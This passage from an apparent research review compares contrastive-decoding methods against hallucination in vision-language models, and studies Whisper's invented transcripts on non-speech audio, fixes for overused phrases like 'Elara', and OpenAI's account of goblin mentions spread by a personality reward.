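| Method | Accuracy with the method | Accuracy with its average shift as a constant |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 86.43% |

Greedy decoding scored about 85.5%. VCD and SID would both have done better if they had shifted every answer by the same amount, and ICD would have done almost as well as it did. A constant shift of about 0.85, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.3, gave the best accuracy, 86.9%. The researchers chose that value using the same questions, which slightly inflates its accuracy. The constants in the table weren't chosen this way, because each is the method's own average shift.

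The internal analysis covers only one model and one benchmark because it requires storing the states of every layer for both runs. Bendre and colleagues therefore leave open whether the result holds for larger models.

### Greedy decoding and random noise in captions

On captions, the researchers tested three models, including two newer ones. They had each model describe 500 MSCOCO photographs and measured CHAIR-S.

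| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD and SID both include the constraint, so the fairest test of their subtraction is to compare them with the constraint alone. VCD did worse than the constraint alone on all three models. SID did worse on the two newer models and slightly better on LLaVA-1.5, by about eight captions out of 500, which could be chance. Greedy decoding scored lowest throughout.

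At its usual setting, the constraint improved the captions without making the model's writing very similar to greedy output. On a separate set of 60 questions, Bendre and colleagues measured the share of distinct tokens that two LLaVA-1.5 answers had in common. Answers from plain sampling had an overlap of 0.34 with greedy answers, and the constraint raised it only to 0.41. The overlap reached 0.97 only when the constraint allowed just the top-scoring token.

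Their last control replaced the subtraction with random noise of about the same average and spread. CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5 was 51.4 with noise modelled on VCD and 57.2 with VCD itself. The corresponding figures for SID were 51.5 and 51.8.

Most of the noise control's benefit probably came from the constraint, which the researchers kept. Noise isn't a plausible remedy for hallucination, and the noise modelled on VCD was small, typically changing a word's odds by a factor of less than 1.5. The control's result differed from that of the constraint alone by only ten captions. More importantly, VCD did worse than both, which suggests that the subtraction undid some of the constraint's benefit.

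Bendre and colleagues also found that, for object words in the captions, all three methods raised the scores of false objects more often than they lowered them. This comparison may be biased against the methods. If a method suppresses a false object, the word never appears in the caption, so the captions contain a disproportionate number of the method's failures.

A second comparison avoids the bias by including the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, whether or not the model wrote them. On LLaVA-1.5, SID raised the scores of real objects by an average of 0.51 and lowered those of false objects by 0.19. On the newer models, it raised both, but real objects gained more, by 0.57 compared with 0.23 on Qwen2.5-VL and by 1.08 compared with 0.43 on InternVL3. For VCD and ICD, the average changes for real and false objects differed by less than 0.1 on every model.

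The researchers count most of these cases as failures because the scores for real and false objects moved in the same direction. But raising every word's score by the same amount doesn't change what a model writes, so the difference between competing words' scores matters more than the direction they move.

### When subtraction favours the true word

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, built a benchmark around this difference. We can rewrite the formula for contrastive decoding in terms of a word's drop, meaning how far its score falls from the real run to the contrast run:

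new score = original score + α × drop

To compare a true word with a false one, we subtract the second word's new score from the first word's:

new lead of true word = original lead + α × (drop of true word − drop of false word)

The subtraction therefore helps only if the true word's score depends more on the real input than the false word's does. If both scores depend on it equally, the subtraction leaves the words' relative chances unchanged, whatever its strength. If the false word's score depends on it more, the subtraction makes the error more likely.

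In the first desk example, "lamp" fell by 1.5 and "computer" did not fall, so the subtraction at α = 1 moved "lamp" from 0.5 behind to 1.0 ahead. Now suppose noise hides the desk, which was making the model expect a computer. "Computer" falls from 5.0 to 3.5, while "lamp" falls only from 4.5 to 4.0. The same subtraction leaves "lamp" 1.5 behind.

Chen and colleagues tested this condition on 2,000 MSCOCO photographs. For each one, the model had to choose which of five objects was visible. The four wrong options were an object that often accompanies something in the picture, one that suits the whole scene, one that doesn't suit it, and one chosen at random. In one example, the right answer was a backpack, and the wrong options were a person, a dining table, a zebra and a sink.

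The researchers read the scores before the plausibility constraint or sampling could affect them. They asked each question five times with the options in a different order, and counted the question as correct if the model answered it correctly at least three times. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5. The margin change is the drop in the true option's score minus the average drop in the false options' scores.

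| Method | Average margin change | Questions with a positive change | Accuracy, α = 1 | Errors corrected | New errors | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | | | 71.1% | | | |
| VCD | −0.029 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.393 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.279 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.254 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 | 87.2% |

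VCD failed here too, and it lowered accuracy on all four models tested. The other three methods gave the true option an advantage on most questions, but SID did so much less consistently than ICD or AvisC.

The researchers raised the strength α from 1 to 3, which tripled every margin change without altering its direction. ICD's changes were small but almost always helpful, so enlarging them corrected more errors. SID's changes were larger in both directions. On questions it turned from right to wrong, it reduced the true option's lead by an average of 2.28, and tripling such changes lost more correct answers than the larger helpful changes gained.

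AvisC shows why a rise or fall in a single option's score can mislead. On the questions it corrected, it raised the strongest false option's score by 16.16 and the other false options' scores by 14.49. It raised the true option's score by 17.44, 1.28 more than it raised the strongest false option's.

ICD's success depended on the model. It lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7% on the smaller version of InstructBLIP and from 21.8% to 12.8% on the larger one. SID and AvisC improved accuracy on all four models.

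### Why the studies disagree about ICD and SID

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. When the object in a yes-or-no question is absent, anything that makes "yes" more likely makes the correct answer, "no", less likely. In a five-option question, an equal increase for every object doesn't change which one is chosen. SID tends to raise real objects more than false ones, as the caption results of Bendre and colleagues also show. This therefore helps with five options but may not help on POPE's yes-or-no questions.

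The five-option test also differs from ordinary description because the model scores the letters A to E, which stand for objects, rather than the objects' names. A model writing "On the desk there is a" has a prior for the word "computer", but no comparable prior for the letter B. The model may still favor an object that suits the scene, but the test leaves out much of the prior that comes from preceding text.

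The accuracy figures are also weak because Chen and colleagues compared the methods using sampling, with no greedy baseline. Suppose the true option has a probability of 60% and its only serious rival 40%. Greedy decoding would always choose the true option, but if the model samples an answer independently for each of the five versions of the question, it gets at least three right only about 68% of the time. Now suppose the contrast run contains no new information and just halves the gap between every pair of scores. Subtracting it makes the original gaps one and a half times as wide, which raises the true option's probability to about 65% and the accuracy to 76%.

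The margin change is calculated without sampling, so random draws can't affect it, but it doesn't rule out this kind of sharpening. The margin compares the true option with the average of the four false ones, and the true option can be well above that average even when one false option scores higher. Widening every gap between options would then increase the margin without correcting the answer. Ordinary sampling at a lower temperature would have been a useful control.

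POPE results from the same study suggest this concern is serious. Chen and colleagues regard AvisC's result as genuine suppression because AvisC confirmed more of the objects that were present and fewer of those that were absent. The table compares Chen and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 with the greedy decoding results of Bendre and colleagues, who also used 9,000 POPE questions on MSCOCO photographs.

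| Decoding | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |
| Greedy, from the other study | 76.7% | 5.7% | 85.5% |

Greedy decoding improved on sampling in both respects, and by more than AvisC did. AvisC's pattern could therefore come from less random decoding alone, although the two studies may have worded their prompts differently.

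A better margin also didn't guarantee better captions. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 46.4% with sampling to 40.2% with ICD and 39.0% with SID. VCD left the share unchanged, and AvisC, which did best on the five-option questions, raised it to 48.0%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that AvisC's captions suffer because the method also changes other words, which then affect what the model writes next. When they gave the ordinary model an opening written by AvisC, the hallucination rate in the rest of its caption rose from 21.3% to 23.3%. Openings written by the other methods raised it to about 22.5%.

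A related experiment added either neutral or descriptive text to the openings of 120 captions. The descriptive text named no new objects, but 31.7% of the continuations that followed it contained a false object, compared with 20.0% after neutral text. The share of object mentions that were false was almost the same, at 24.1% and 23.7%. The model mentioned 195 objects after descriptive text and 135 after neutral text, so the descriptive text seems to have led it to name more objects without making each mention less reliable. The neutral text may also have discouraged detail, since it included wording about adding no new visual information.

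The evidence against VCD is fairly consistent across the three studies, and Zhuang and colleagues had also found that contrast with a noisy image lowered accuracy on POPE. SID's subtraction seems to favour real objects over false ones, but two studies found that SID produced worse captions than greedy decoding. ICD has weaker support, because its effect was tiny on POPE and reversed on InstructBLIP. AvisC has the best margins but appears in only one of the studies, without a greedy baseline.

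None of the three studies tests the cross-image method. Their results may not carry over to it, because an unrelated photograph contains much less information about the original than a noisy copy does. But on POPE, the method's contrast run may lean towards "no", as VCD's did, because an unrelated photograph will often lack the object in the question. A test with greedy decoding, the constraint alone and a constant shift would show how much of the method's gain depends on the second photograph.

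## Observations of systems in use: invented speech and overused phrases

Benchmark questions can show whether a suppression method works, but not how often a learned prior causes trouble for users. Users notice some priors because the same words keep turning up for unrelated inputs, which is the pattern a persistence test is designed to detect. Records of such cases can show how often the words appear and the drawbacks of removing them. They are usually less informative about causes, because nobody held everything else constant.

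### Speech that nobody spoke

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, has an encoder that turns a recording into internal representations and a decoder that writes the transcript from them. The decoder is a language model, and it may write fluent sentences even when the recording contains only silence or noise. These sentences are hallucinations, meaning text that the input doesn't support. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) puts downloads of one version, large-v3, at about 4.6 million a month.

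In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text when transcribing real speech. They took 13,140 short segments from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran Whisper on the segments in April 2023 and again in May, then looked for cases where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and were both longer than the human transcript. They checked these cases by hand and found invented passages in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total.

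One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers judged that 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful: 19% had violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% had made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% had false signs of authority, such as thanks to viewers or a web address.

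The 1.4% is probably too low. The method finds only text that changes between runs, so it would miss stock phrases that appeared in both transcripts, which are the phrases that most clearly come from a fixed prior.

Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of segments) than for the control group (1.2%). The aphasia recordings also had more time without speech, 41% of their duration compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that included both factors, time without speech predicted invented text, while aphasia was only a weak predictor. This fits Bayes' rule, since the prior matters most when the sound provides little evidence. But people who pause more may also speak differently in other ways.

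When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. The same segments had produced invented text in 312 of 374 earlier runs, so chance can't explain much of the drop. The researchers attribute the drop to an update to Whisper that November.

They also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favours the competitors because the researchers had chosen the segments on which Whisper failed. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise.

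### The same few phrases

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings that contained no speech, only sounds such as animals, machines and noise, or silence. The model produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. Two phrases made up about 35% of this output, and the ten most common phrases made up half.

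| Output | Share of all invented outputs | On the removal list |
|---|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% | No |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% | Yes |
| so | 3.8% | No |
| thank you for watching | 2.6% | Yes |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.5% | Yes |

The phrases evidently come from video captions, but they may reflect more than a linguistic prior. If captions in the training data thanked viewers while the closing music played, Whisper could have learned to associate that kind of sound with those words, much as an image model can learn from photographs that computers often appear with desks.

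The sound in a recording doesn't determine which phrase Whisper invents. When the researchers cut or extended 200 recordings to different lengths, at most 31% of the invented outputs matched what the original recording had produced. Length also greatly affected how often Whisper invented text. It did so for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second versions.

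Barański and colleagues also ran a controlled version of the test for pauses, adding other sounds before or after the speech in 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. With ten seconds of added sound, 11.9% of the transcripts contained repeated loops or known stock phrases, and with 30 seconds, 44.5% did. Silence had a similar effect to noise. Since the speech was unchanged, the added material must have caused the errors. Part of the rise may come from Whisper processing long recordings in 30-second pieces.

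To remove the phrases, the researchers listed outputs that appeared more than four times and that a separate language model scored as improbable in ordinary English. The second condition protects real speech, but it keeps "thank you", the most common invention, off the list. A program then deletes loops and listed phrases from finished transcripts. To avoid deleting real speech, it can check whether the sounds in the recording match the phrase.

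The researchers measured the result by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of added words. For speech with new sounds before or after it, the rate fell from 104.8% to 17.1%. The share of transcripts with detected inventions fell from 21.3% to zero, but this was inevitable, because the researchers detected inventions with the same list they used to delete them.

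A voice activity detector, which removes the parts of a recording without speech before Whisper processes it, did better alone than the list did, with a word error rate of 8.0%. Using both lowered the rate to 6.5%. These figures don't show how much real speech the list would remove from ordinary recordings, where a speaker may end a talk with "thanks for watching".

### Retraining the model to stay silent

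In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of its transcripts. Each layer of Whisper's decoder divides attention among 20 heads that work separately. The researchers switched off one numbered head at a time and counted how many of 8,732 recordings of city sounds still produced any text. Heads 1, 6 and 11 contributed most to the invented text. The researchers then retrained only those heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio, with an empty transcript as the correct answer.

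| Version of Whisper large-v3 | City sounds that produced text | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining the three heads added about seven errors per 10,000 words on clear speech, while retraining the whole decoder on the same material left it useless for recognising speech. The "three heads" are actually 96 of 640, because the researchers retrained the heads with those three numbers in each of the 32 layers. They also chose the heads using the same city sounds on which they report the improvement, so the gain may be smaller on other sounds.

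Wang and colleagues' original rate of 99.97% is much higher than the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found for the same version of Whisper. One reason is that Wang and colleagues counted any output, even a full stop. In Zolkepli's test on 42 recordings of room noise, large-v3 produced output for every recording, but the output contained words for only 61.9%.

The speech in the table comes from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, so it can't reveal damage to other languages. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted ten features of the encoder's internal state that were associated with invented text, leaving Whisper's weights unchanged. The share of city sounds that Whisper's own filter treated as speech fell from 96.0% to 30.7%, and the word error rate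 on clear English rose only from 2.11% to 2.38%. On one set of Chinese recordings, however, the character error rate rose from 9.3% to 42.9%, partly because the tool they used to find the features had not been trained on Chinese speech.

Zolkepli checked for another cost that English audiobooks would miss: whether a model that no longer invents "thank you for watching" can still transcribe the phrase when someone says it. From a list of 40,891 phrases that Whisper is known to invent, Zolkepli took those seen at least twice and used speech synthesisers to produce recordings of them in 83 languages. The experiment then retrained large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used non-speech audio with empty transcripts and some real speech, but only one also used the synthetic phrases. This pair had the settings that Zolkepli judged best:

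| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech recordings that produced words | Spoken phrases transcribed | Word error rate, clear English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Retrained without the phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained with the phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

The two retrained models have the same word error rate on clear English, yet one transcribed far fewer of the phrases. A small change in word error rate on LibriSpeech is therefore weak evidence that suppression is selective. Wang and colleagues didn't test *Calm-Whisper* on spoken versions of the phrases, so it may also miss them when someone says them.

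This pair is an exception in one respect. Adding the phrases made the model write words less often on non-speech recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs, and it improved the transcription of spoken phrases in 32. The original's 99.9% overstates the problem in ordinary use, because Zolkepli collected most of these recordings by looking for ones on which large-v3 wrote words.

Zolkepli argues that a model needs to encounter the same words both as inventions and as real speech. The pairs don't quite establish this, because adding the phrases also reduced the share of empty transcripts in the training material from 77% to 47%. Adding the same number of recordings of unrelated sentences would have tested whether the particular phrases mattered. The test recordings also came from the same synthesisers as the training recordings, which probably improved the results. Every retrained model did worse than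 the original across 58 languages. For the model in the table, the average character error rate rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

The two retraining studies reached different conclusions about which parts of the model to retrain. When Zolkepli retrained only attention, with the spoken phrases included in the training material, the models still wrote words for 76% to 91% of the non-speech recordings. Retraining the feed-forward networks as well reduced this to between 24% and 81%. Wang and colleagues got a large reduction by retraining attention heads alone, but they used different sounds, a looser definition of invented text, and no speech in the training material. Neither result shows that the prior is stored in the retrained part, since changing one part can compensate for a fault in another.

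### Names and phrases that models overuse

Chat models also reuse the same names and phrases across unrelated requests. A story may have a heroine called Elara whose voice is "barely above a whisper". This is a fault of style rather than a hallucination, because a fictional character can have any name, so the text doesn't contradict its input or state anything false about the world.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, identified such phrases by having a model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts and comparing the frequency of each word or phrase with its frequency in human writing:

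overuse = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

For Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, the ratio was 85,513 for "Elara" and 1,192 for the combination "heart", "hammered" and "ribs". The largest ratios belong to words that people hardly ever write, so a word can have a very large ratio without appearing often in the model's text. The single-word ratios also come from comparing stories with general word frequencies, which makes any word typical of fiction, such as "stammered", look more overused than it is. The ratios for phrases are fairer because the human texts were mostly stories too.

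Ratios this high are hard to explain by human writing alone, because a model that matched its training text would use "Elara" about as often as people do. Greedy decoding could account for some of the excess, and later training for more. Earlier studies cited by Paech and colleagues found that training on human preferences makes a model's output less varied.

The simplest way to suppress a phrase is to ban its first token, which also bans every other word that starts with it. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word removes "cat" too. Paech and colleagues instead let the model write the whole phrase, then go back to where it began and try again:

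1. After each token, check whether the text now contains a listed phrase.
2. If it does, return to the phrase's first token and multiply that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
3. Apply a plausibility constraint and draw again.
4. If the same token comes up anyway, accept it and continue.

The last two steps allow a listed word when nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 as the next word and "Mural" 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is about a twentieth as probable, which is below the cut-off of a tenth, so the model writes "Tapestry". At 0.4, "Tapestry" would fall to about 0.0001, and the model would usually write "Mural".

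Going back so often reduced the rate of text generation by 69% with 1,000 listed phrases and by 96% with 8,000. The researchers therefore also used the sampler to collect training examples for a method they call final token preference optimisation (FTPO). Each example contains the text before a listed phrase, the token to avoid (such as "Elara"), and several acceptable alternatives (such as "Nadia" and "Freya"). Training raises the alternatives' logits until they exceed the unwanted token's by a set margin. A penalty keeps the logits of all other tokens close to their original values.

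Using Gemma 3 12B, they compared these methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The table gives the results for the list of 8,000 phrases.

| Method | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality, out of 100 | Score for long stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| Ban on first tokens | | 28 | |
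| Backtracking sampler | 100% | Above the original | |
| FTPO | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

Banning first tokens caused repetition, misspellings and incoherent text. Most image studies never measured this kind of damage to useful priors. DPO removed about as many phrases as FTPO but made the writing much worse, so how a method changes the probabilities matters as well as how much it suppresses. FTPO worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed only 66% of a shorter list of phrases and the researchers had to restrict training to the final layer to avoid damage.

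GPT-5 scored the quality of the shorter pieces, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories. These models can probably recognise the collapse caused by token bans, but they may penalise stock phrases less than people would, since they may overuse similar ones. The reduction also covers only listed phrases. A model that replaced Elara with Freya in every story would score perfectly, and the study would not detect the repetition because it measures vocabulary only within each text.

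Paech and colleagues, like Zolkepli, checked whether the models could still use the suppressed words when they were appropriate. They asked for stories that included a listed phrase three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary writing but still allowed them when the user asked.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't publish how often the words appeared before the launch, so we can't tell how many users would have noticed.

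The words were concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses contained, on average, nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses did. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward it had used to train this personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

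The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, where mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI suggests that some of the rewarded answers became examples for later training, which made the words even more likely. If so, the models learned the prior partly from their own text. That could help explain how a phrase becomes a thousand times more common than in human writing. This is better evidence about causes than a count of phrases, but OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the reward.

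OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

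The instruction discourages the model from using the words but leaves the learned habit in place, while the changes to the reward and the data are meant to stop later models from learning it. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the words appeared after either remedy, or for any effect on the rest of the writing.
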